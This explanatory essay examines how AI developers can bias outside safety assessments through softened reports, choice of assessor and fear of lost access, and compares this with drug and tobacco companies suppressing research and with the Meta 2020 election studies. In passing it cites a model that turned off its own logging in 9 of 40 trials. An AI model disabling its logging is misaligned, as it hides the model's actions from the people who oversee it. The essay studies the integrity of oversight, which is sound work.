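Instead of withdrawing unfavorable reports, developers might get assessors to soften them. In the example where the assessor examines all 200 developers, suppose half of the unfavorable reports were softened enough for readers to take them as favorable. This would add 40 unsafe developers to the 20 that earned favorable reports, and 10 safe developers to the 80 that earned them. Of the 150 developers with seemingly favorable reports, 60 would be unsafe, or 40%, up from 20% before.

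Softening a finding is harder to detect than withdrawing a report because every developer still has a published report. Announcing assessments in advance therefore doesn't help readers detect it. The softened wording can also be true. For example, "The model sometimes behaved unexpectedly" accurately describes a model that turned off its own logging in 9 of 40 trials.

Readers who suspect softening can discount favorable reports, but a safe developer with a clean report would then face the same 40% suspicion as an unsafe developer whose report had been softened. Safe developers therefore have a reason to want contracts that leave the wording to the assessor, which would make their good results more believable.

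### Choosing the assessor

A developer can get the same result by choosing its assessor, without influencing the report. Suppose one honest assessor runs long tests and finds fault with 80% of unsafe developers and 20% of safe ones. Another, equally honest, runs short tests and finds fault with 40% and 10%. If 100 unsafe and 100 safe developers all hire the second, 60 unsafe developers and 90 safe ones receive favorable reports. A developer with a favorable report again has a 40% chance of being unsafe, although nobody has changed or withheld anything.

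*Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, analyzes this kind of influence with the example of a prosecutor who must report the full results of an investigation but can choose how to investigate. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, despite reasoning correctly from complete results. A developer that sets the scope of an assessment has a similar power, but it would prefer tests that miss problems.

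A sponsor's choices can eventually change what a whole field believes. Holman and Bruner's main case in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) comes from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

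With funding from drug companies, researchers like Morganroth and Winkle published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard. A large trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more. The companies had no need to corrupt Morganroth, because he had held the same views before he took industry money.

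Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that selection alone could produce such an outcome. In it, 20 researchers choose between two options, which can stand for no treatment and a drug. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%. In each round, the researchers run trials of whichever option they think is better, and update their beliefs correctly from their own results and their colleagues'. But their methods differ, so some see a higher success rate for the drug than others do.

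A company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials and doesn't directly affect the researcher's beliefs. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. Funded researchers therefore supply more of the evidence, and more newcomers copy their methods.

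Even a small amount of company funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it even less likely. Differences in method sometimes misled the group without any funding, but if everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favor. Holman and Bruner found that public funding did not reliably correct the bias and could make it worse, because an agency that rewards the most productive researchers may give more money to those whom industry has already made productive.

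*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to research on technology companies. In AI evaluation, privileged access can have the effect that money has in the model. An assessor whose methods suit developers gets to study more models, publishes more and trains more of the people who later work elsewhere. This selection would be hard to prove, because every report would be sincere. So far, developers have not always chosen the mildest critic. Anthropic invited METR in for the autumn study only months after METR's harsh review in May.

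### Fear of losing access

An assessor may also soften its own report to protect its relationship with the developer. Suppose it can publish a blunt version or a milder one. Let *B* be the extra value of the blunt version, *p* the added risk that publishing it ends the relationship, and *V* the value of all later access. The assessor does better with the blunt version only if *B* is greater than *p* × *V*.

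To illustrate how large the right-hand side can be with invented numbers, suppose each assessment leads to another 90% of the time, so the assessor can expect nine more. If bluntness adds a 20% risk of losing them all, the expected loss is 1.8 assessments. An assessor that cares only about the public good might reasonably decide that one blunt paragraph isn't worth that loss. If assessors softened half of their unfavorable reports for this reason, the chance that a developer with a favorable report is unsafe would again be 40%, even if no developer had made a threat.

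Self-censorship should therefore affect minor criticisms most. A warning that a model could cause a catastrophe is worth far more than 1.8 routine assessments, but an embarrassing detail is not. METR has admitted that it sometimes left marginal, unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, which fits this pattern. The pressure to self-censor should also grow as access improves, because an assessor with a desk inside the company has more to lose than one with a week of early access.

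Cutting off a critic can hurt the developer too. If the public knows about the relationship, readers will suspect that the developer is hiding bad findings, as they would if it withdrew a report they were expecting. This lowers the risk for a well-known assessor, but it does little for one whose contract keeps its work secret.

Sponsors sometimes end relationships with researchers over their findings. According to Holman and Bruner, the companies funding Winkle canceled his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects of the heart drugs and began to study them more rigorously.

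Two cases in which AI developers cut off access are less clear, because neither developer was punishing an assessor for a published finding. The Sora artists lost access after opening the tool to the public, and OpenAI lost access to Claude as a direct competitor of Anthropic. OpenAI also kept working with METR after the unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer could punish an assessor without revoking its access, by leaving it out of the next round of tests, and an NDA might prevent the assessor from explaining why. If no developer ever publicly cut off a critic, the reason could be that developers tolerate criticism, or that assessors have learned how much criticism they can safely publish.

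## How did drug and tobacco companies suppress unfavorable findings?

Outsiders have been assessing AI models for only a few years, and NDAs cover much of their communication with developers. Drug and tobacco companies have dealt with outside researchers for longer, and lawsuits, inquiries and sworn testimony have exposed some of those private dealings, including several cases in which a company tried to block publication of a result.

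### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It dominated the market partly because its maker said that rival versions were not equivalent. To prove this, Flint Laboratories, then its maker, hired Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had already published a letter favoring Synthroid. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, describes what followed.

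The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 barred her data from being "published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. She assumed the clause was routine. UCSF's rules forbade it, but nobody there had to check the contract before she signed.

Her team gave 22 women each of four levothyroxine products in random order. At the end of 1990, Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. The four products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone to the bloodstream in much the same way. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study and sent its complaints to the university's chancellor and vice chancellors. Two university investigations found only minor problems. UCSF asked Boots for specific allegations of misconduct to investigate, but Boots did not respond.

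JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it 12 days earlier. A university lawyer had previously assured her that such clauses had never prevented publication. According to *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, he had also assured her that UCSF would defend her. His successor's office told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Public Citizen also wrote that a Boots executive had threatened one of the authors with a lawsuit, which the company denied.

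Boots never had to sue, because the clause was enough to stop publication once the authors thought they might have to pay for their own defense. Dong had relied on an assurance about how such clauses worked in practice, much as METR relied on its informal understanding with OpenAI. But by 1995 the company had a new owner, the university had different lawyers, and Boots was about to sell its drug business to the German company BASF for $1.4 billion.

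The company also used its access to Dong's data. In 1995 two of its employees and a third author published their own analysis of her team's results, without crediting the team, in a journal where one of the three was an associate editor. They adjusted for the patients' hormone levels before treatment and concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. Dong's team had rejected this adjustment, partly because it produced negative hormone levels, which are impossible.

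Confidentiality made it harder for the authors to get help. The American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now sold Synthroid, to allow publication. The paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the paper. The motion narrowly failed. The association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll.

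The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll that the company had misbranded Synthroid and had not disclosed Dong's study. Knoll then agreed to stop blocking the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged. Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had defended the company by saying, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Rennie, who worked at both JAMA and UCSF, admitted that the study was not perfect but found it hard to believe that the company would have objected so strenuously if the study had found Synthroid superior.

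The delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong's team had estimated that cheaper products could save $356 million a year, so the loss could be that high only if patients would have switched soon after the study ended. Public Citizen estimated a loss of at least $258 million at wholesale prices between 1993 and 1996, if Synthroid's market share had fallen from 85% to 25%. Even that might be too high, because many doctors were not persuaded. *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* notes that professional societies have consistently criticized the FDA's test of equivalence, and that the thyroid association advises against switching products.

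### The Remune trial

Researchers at UCSF had a similar dispute with a sponsor in 2000, and this time the university backed them. James Kahn of UCSF and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard had led a trial of Remune in 2,527 patients at 77 medical centers. The Immune Response Corporation hoped Remune would strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV. The researchers stopped the trial early, in May 1999, after an independent safety board found no sign of clinical benefit.

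In January 2000 the company refused to hand over the final data. It said its own consultant would do the analysis, although the study's protocol had assigned that job to the researchers, according to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000). The company later offered the data in return for a veto over publications.

The researchers already had the data prepared for the safety board. They estimated that it included 95% of the cases of worsening illness in the final data, so they used it to write their paper. They sent the company a draft in July and adopted some of its comments. In September the company started arbitration to block the paper, but JAMA published it on November 1. According to UCSF (2000), the company demanded $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university. The university filed a counterclaim and sought the missing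 data.

Ronald Moss, a vice president of Immune Response, said the company had tried to stop publication "only because we think there was important information excluded" (Gottlieb, 2000, *Immune Response Corporation tried to block report on failure of Remune*). It pointed to a group of 250 patients who gave blood more often, in which its analysis showed a steeper fall in the virus among those on Remune. The researchers' paper did cover this group, using the method specified in the protocol, and found no significant difference in the amount of virus. Kahn objected that the company had picked its measurement times after the fact.

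The company also argued that all the trial's investigators should have reviewed the manuscript first, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. But Kahn said the company had repeatedly refused to give his team the investigators' addresses. The company's shares fell 23% the day after it announced the arbitration, cutting its market value by $39.4 million.

James (2000), in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*, made a better case for Immune Response's view of the science but condemned its legal action. The trial's planners had expected about 6% of patients a year to develop AIDS or die. Because new HIV drugs worked so well, only 0.73% a year did so by the original definition. The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit, in which case it was inconclusive and didn't prove that Remune had failed. The company could have published this objection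 without stopping anyone else's paper.

### Nancy Olivieri's duty to warn patients

Patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, often need regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up in their organs. In the 1990s the Canadian drug company Apotex sponsored Nancy Olivieri's tests of deferiprone, a drug that removes iron, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children.

Olivieri's 1993 contract for one trial let Apotex control her data until a year after the trial ended. According to Schafer (2020), it barred disclosure "to any third party" without the company's permission. The contract for a separate long-term trial had no confidentiality clause. In early 1996 Olivieri found signs in that trial's data that the drug lost its effect over time. The hospital's research ethics board agreed that she had to tell patients.

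Apotex disputed the risk. On May 24, 1996, it ended both trials, as both contracts allowed, and warned Olivieri of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. It said it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". Ending the trials cut off the drug, and some patients did not want to return to the unpleasant standard treatment. The university's dean of medicine persuaded Apotex to resume the supply, but the company stopped it again that fall and then supplied the drug irregularly.

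Olivieri presented her findings at a scientific meeting despite the company's attempts to stop her. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and told patients and regulators despite more legal warnings. She published in 1998. Unlike Dong, she had a doctors' mutual defense organization paying for her lawyers. The threats still had some effect. On her attorney's advice, she would not speak to Rennie for his 1997 editorial.

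Apotex described the dispute as a scientific disagreement, and later accused Olivieri of breaking the trial's protocol. It obtained a restricted European license for deferiprone in 1999, and Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Ferriprox* records later Canadian approvals under that brand name. But Olivieri had a duty to warn patients whether or not the drug proved useful. Patients have not given informed consent if they agree to stay in a trial without being told of a risk that their doctor has reasonable grounds to suspect.

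Two inquiries reached opposite conclusions about Olivieri's conduct. The hospital commissioned the first from Arnold Naimark, a former university president, and she and her supporters declined to take part. In December 1998 he found that she had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. The Canadian Association of University Teachers commissioned the second from Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie, and published their report in 2001. They found that she had no such duty, because Apotex had already ended the trials and the board no longer had authority over the patients' treatment.

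CAUT was not a neutral sponsor, since it had intervened on Olivieri's side in 1999. But its committee had documents from both sides, which Naimark did not. The committee found that Naimark had relied on incorrect testimony, including some from Gideon Koren, Olivieri's colleague, who still received research money from Apotex. Koren had sent anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and denied it until DNA evidence identified him. Thompson, Baird and Downie's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* discusses later decisions by three other bodies under headings that include "Exoneration of Dr. Olivieri".

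The CAUT committee also criticized the hospital and the University of Toronto for giving Olivieri no effective support until 1999. The university had been discussing a large donation with Apotex since 1991, and in 1998 the two agreed in principle on $30 million for the university and its hospitals. These talks don't prove that the money explains the lack of support, but the committee warned that administrators negotiating a gift may struggle to stay objective when the donor is in a dispute with a researcher.

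### Victor DeNoble at Philip Morris

Philip Morris employed Victor DeNoble, so it controlled his laboratory as well as his publications. The company hired him in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. He described the work to a federal court two decades after it ended, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*.

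DeNoble's rats could press a lever to inject themselves with nicotine, and they kept pressing it. They stopped when he gave them a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when he gave them one that blocks it only elsewhere in the body. This showed that the rats were seeking nicotine's effect on the brain. Newspapers later reported that the study had found nicotine addictive, but DeNoble testified that self-administration is one sign of an addictive drug and does not prove addiction by itself.

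Philip Morris approved a paper by its researcher Victor DeNoble in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. In July managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled hearing that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. The company encouraged him to publish only one study, in which rats behaved normally after he stopped giving them nicotine. An internal memo called that result the "most important for PM and the industry", because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. Philip Morris could make nicotine look safer by choosing which of his results to release, without altering any paper.

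On April 5, 1984, Philip Morris closed the laboratory and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He was told that the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the next week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone.

His confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985, Philip Morris refused him permission to publish. When he and a colleague presented one of their studies at a conference the next year, a company lawyer wrote that this breached the agreement. They also sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), a paper submitted that year was again withdrawn before publication.

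Congressman Henry Waxman made the 1983 paper public in March 1994 during an investigation of the tobacco industry. The journal's former editor, who had kept the matter confidential for a decade, confirmed the withdrawal to the FDA and Waxman, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. In April, tobacco executives testified under oath to Waxman's subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking* recounts. DeNoble testified two weeks later.

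Philip Morris denied suppressing the research. It said that it had never sought an injunction, that employers normally review their staff's papers, and that DeNoble had published five papers based on his nicotine work there. Even if all of this is true, the company didn't need an injunction against someone whose job and contract it controlled. Waxman himself said that the company owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it. AI developers have similar control over studies by their own staff, which is one reason to have outsiders assess their models.

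### The tobacco industry's research councils

Tobacco companies also paid for outside research that suited them. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. The companies aimed to amplify scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease, partly by funding research. Industry lawyers chose some of the council's "special projects" with future lawsuits in mind.

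Tobacco companies recruited researchers in Southeast Asia to play down the effects of secondhand smoke and paid them through the Washington law firm Covington & Burling, according to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*. These researchers attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. A company that chooses its projects and researchers this way may never need to block an unfavorable paper.

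Much of this is known through American lawsuits, in which each side can usually demand the other's internal documents. A 1998 settlement with US states also required tobacco companies to put their document collections online. Historians and health researchers have used the documents ever since. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, for example, used them to study Philip Morris's ties to a research institute in Bangkok.

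DeNoble's testimony and the memo about his work were evidence in the federal government's case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006). Judge Gladys Kessler found against Philip Morris and several other companies, writing that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents" (quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*). If companies destroyed documents, even these large archives are incomplete.

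### How common was this?

These cases show that companies can suppress findings for years. Dong's team waited more than six years to publish, and Philip Morris kept DeNoble's paper from the public for more than ten. Companies had less success when researchers had their own copy of the data, as Kahn did, or someone to pay their lawyers, as Olivieri did.

These cases can't show how often companies suppress findings, because each became known only after a company lost control of the information. If a researcher signed a similar contract and complied, there may be no record outside the company. There are other known cases, but they don't solve this problem. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of the hormone drug tibolone that ended early because the drug increased the risk of breast cancer returning. The results were not published until a year and a half later, although the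 manufacturer had reportedly informed regulators and participants.

In a survey published alongside Dong's paper, nearly 20% of about 2,100 life scientists said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of the 410 who had, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether sponsors or the scientists had wanted those delays, and someone bound by a confidentiality agreement might not have reported a delay.

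Contracts that allowed interference were much more common. Rennie cites a study of research centers run jointly by universities and companies, in which 35% of signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let it delay them. Many of those sponsors may never have used these rights, but UCSF's lawyers had also never seen a sponsor use an approval clause to prevent publication until Boots did.

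## Does industry sponsorship change what studies conclude?

Researchers estimate how much sponsorship affects a whole field, not just the cases that come to light, by gathering many studies of one kind, sorting them by who paid, and comparing the findings. They look for sponsorship bias, a systematic tendency for sponsored studies to favor the sponsor. Lisa Bero, who has run several such comparisons, calls this work "meta-research", or research on research, in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

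Medicine is a good field for comparing the conclusions of studies with different funders. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine.

### Results and conclusions

A study can favor its sponsor in its results (what the researchers measured) or in its conclusions (what they think the measurements show). Suppose a trial finds that a new painkiller works slightly better than a placebo but causes more nausea. One author might conclude that the drug is effective and well tolerated, and another that the benefit is too small to justify the nausea.

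Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* examines the two separately. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues wrote the current version of the review in 2017, combining 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared results about harm, too few to show a difference either way. Sponsored studies were also 17% less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results.

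Poor methods don't explain the gap. Standard checklists for trials cover whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these points, and sponsored studies did better on the last one. A reader who applied the checklist to each study would therefore have missed whatever was biasing the sponsored ones.

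### Reviews of passive smoking

The gap can be much larger when authors have more room for judgment. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, studied 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

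Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status. A tie to the industry was the only factor associated with finding no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely as others to reach this conclusion. The odds ratio is much larger because it compares odds, which were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for everyone else, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment. The estimate is also imprecise (the margin of error runs from 16 to 477) because only two authors with ties didn't conclude there was no harm.

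The comparison can't show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies sought out sympathetic scientists, so some of these authors might have written the same article unpaid. Either way, the effect on someone trying to learn from the literature in the 1990s was much the same.

Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that researchers have found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. She points instead to how sponsors frame the question, how they conduct the study and whether they publish it. Publication is the hardest of these to study because it requires knowing about studies that were never published.

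### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the antidepressant trials reported to the FDA with those published in journals. The FDA receives trial results whether or not a journal publishes them, and Erick Turner had worked there as a reviewer. His team obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a matching article on each trial. When they found none, they wrote to the company to ask whether the trial had been published.

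The FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable, usually by whether the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance. The table shows what happened to these trials.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
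| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. Of the trials in the FDA's files, 51% were positive. Eleven of the articles presented a questionable or negative trial as a success by highlighting a result other than the primary one. Nine of these omitted the primary result, and two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which express a drug's advantage over a placebo relative to how much patients' scores vary. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. Leaving out the unpublished trials, but still using the FDA's numbers, raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase comes from how the journal articles reported the remaining trials. By this rough split, missing trials raised the average somewhat more than favorable reporting did.

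All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues counted all the trials, so the literature exaggerated a real benefit. They couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Companies had sponsored all 74 trials, so the study compared the public record of sponsored research with the full record, not with independent research.

### Why the list had to be complete

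A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on, specify its methods beforehand, and later submit the results, including raw data. Turner's team therefore knew which trials had taken place and which result each was supposed to report. They could tell when a trial had not been published or when an article had replaced the planned result with another.

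Published articles alone would not have revealed the problem. Researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its size or precision. The plot looks lopsided if small trials with disappointing results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots of the published trials in Turner's data for each of the 12 drugs. None was visibly lopsided, even though nearly a third of the trials were missing. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

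This also helps explain why quality checklists miss sponsorship bias. Lundh and colleagues found no more selective reporting in sponsored studies than in others, but a reviewer who has only the article can't easily tell whether its authors replaced the main result.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same title, with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of them positive, and journals had published all 15. Of the other 15, journals accurately reported seven as failures, or 47%, up from a slightly revised 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The last two appeared only in a joint article, whose authors pooled the trials and changed how they handled patients who had dropped out, which turned two failures into one success.

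The inflation of the effect size fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, and vanished when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They found no bias for the two newest drugs. In the meantime, leading medical journals had begun to refuse trials not registered in advance, and a 2007 US law had required companies to register trials and post results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably helped, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement was lax, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines went uncollected.

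### Do sponsors just back better drugs?

Companies can innocently get good results because they have little reason to spend millions testing drugs they expect to fail. They might also compare their drugs with weak competitors, or have the money to run better trials. Oostrom (2024) tested these explanations in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors.

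Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Wyeth alone funded 14 trials that compared the two, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved.

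Oostrom found that companies sponsor more effective drugs and test them against worse competitors. Both practices probably contribute to the gap in simpler comparisons, including many that Cochrane combined. But they can't explain the 49%, because that figure comes from comparing trials that tested the same drug against the same competitor.

Sponsors also bear some blame when they test a drug against a weak competitor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can leave a doctor unsure whether the drug is better than what patients already take.

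Better trial design doesn't explain the difference. For the same pair of drugs, sponsored and other trials were similar in size, length, dosage and the severity of patients' illness, and adjusting for these features barely changed the result. Timing explains a little of the difference, because sponsored trials tend to come earlier, and a drug that wins approval partly through lucky results will look worse in later trials. When Oostrom used only trials conducted after approval, the effect shrank by 15%.

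Most of the remaining effect seems to come from selective publication. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while for other trials the result made less difference. Adding 77 known but unpublished trials reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%. There were probably many more unpublished trials, since only 23% of the 163 suitable trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. If the missing trials resembled the 77 known ones, including them all would remove about 90% of the effect.

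That last figure is a rough calculation with a wide margin of error, and features of trials that Oostrom couldn't observe, such as how closely doctors monitored patients, could also contribute to the sponsorship effect. But the figure fits with Turner's findings. So does the fact that the effect was smaller after 2005, when journals began to require registration, although other rules and attitudes were changing too.

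### Studies that find little or no bias

Antidepressants account for most of the 49%, so it should not be taken as typical of medicine. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of the question. Five found that sponsored trials had better results and six did not, though only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

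Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, provide the most important null result. They combined comparisons covering 2,725 trials and found no clear difference between commercially funded trials and others. When they separated the comparisons by what earlier researchers had asked, those based only on who paid showed no exaggeration, but trials whose funder was in a position to influence them exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average, with a margin of error from 3% to 21%.

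Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, which makes the difference less likely to be due to chance, but they want others to confirm it. If it holds up, a sponsor's control over a study's design, analysis and reporting affects the conclusions more than its funding does.

Newer work hasn't settled whether sponsorship changes conclusions. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026) reports that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to reach favorable conclusions about meat, but few of the studies had such ties, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes an analysis of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Industry had funded 68% of them, and those trials typically favored the sponsor, but the researchers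 said this did not necessarily prove bias.

*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) goes further and proposes abandoning the idea of funding bias. Using a case study, it argues that nobody can assume industry-funded studies produce different results, and that critics stigmatize private research because of its origin. This is a fair warning against dismissing a study because a company paid for it. It is less persuasive as an objection to Turner's work, because his team took the companies' own trials at face value and counted how many reached the public.

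### From drug trials to AI models

Nobody could repeat Turner's study for AI, because there is no complete list of assessments. METR's list covers only published reports, so it omits any assessment that a developer kept private or quietly withdrew from. Assessors also rarely commit publicly to one main measure before they start, so a reader can't tell whether the result at the top of a report is the one they set out to measure.

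Oostrom's method would work better, at least for models that anyone can use. Researchers could compare tests of the same model with and without the developer's involvement, provided that the developer hadn't changed the model in between without announcing it. They couldn't make this comparison for an unreleased model, because every outside assessment depends on the developer.

Medical researchers would probably count that dependence as sponsorship even if no money changed hands. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, treats free drugs, equipment and services as indirect financial support. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting them, asks authors to disclose such support and the funder's exact role in designing, conducting, analyzing and reporting the trial. METR already discloses much of this by describing its free computing and the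 developer's rights over the text.

The finding by Nejstgaard and colleagues is the most relevant to access agreements. A developer that sets the scope of an assessment and must approve the report has the kind of influence that was associated with exaggerated benefits in drug trials, whether or not it pays the assessor. On that evidence, the power to veto a report may bias an assessor's findings more than a fee would.

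The size of the sponsorship effect doesn't carry over to AI assessments. Drug companies often run trials themselves and have a single product to sell, while AI assessors are separate organizations that usually go looking for problems. But an assessor's verdict that a risk is "low" requires a good deal of judgment, which makes it more like a review of passive smoking than a count of patients who recovered. Readers can at least check such a verdict against the evidence printed beside it, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of its employees.

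## Did Meta's role compromise the 2020 US election studies?

Evidence from drug trials suggests that a sponsor's control over a study may bias it more than the sponsor's money does. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave up an unusual amount of control in 2020, when it let outside academics study how the two platforms affected that year's US presidential election. It promised not to block any result, and the academics took no pay from it. But Meta kept the data and still ran the platforms, so the project shows how much influence a company can have over research it can't veto.

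### The agreement

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other members. Meta's researchers worked with them as co-authors. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) set out the main terms in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The lead authors, all academics, had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta publicly agreed that papers would not need its approval for their findings. The team also preregistered its analyses, filing its plans before the data were available. This made it hard for either side to replace a disappointing measure with a more favorable one later, as had happened in some antidepressant trials.

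Meta paid the research costs and handled the data on individual users, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Meta could also refuse anything that would endanger users' privacy or break a legal duty.

The academics could have seen the raw data if they had become temporary employees of Meta, as researchers who work with social media companies often do. They declined because they wanted no financial tie to the company. This made them more dependent on Meta's staff. They checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

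### Four experiments

The team published three experiments in July 2023 and a fourth in May 2024. In each, they changed what some users saw or paid them to stay off the platform, then compared their political attitudes with those of a control group. Iyer (2023) summarizes the designs and results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

| Experiment | Effect on what people saw or knew | Effect on polarization |
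|---|---|---|
| Show the newest posts first instead of letting Meta's algorithm rank them | On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half | None detected |
| Remove posts that other people had reshared | Less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
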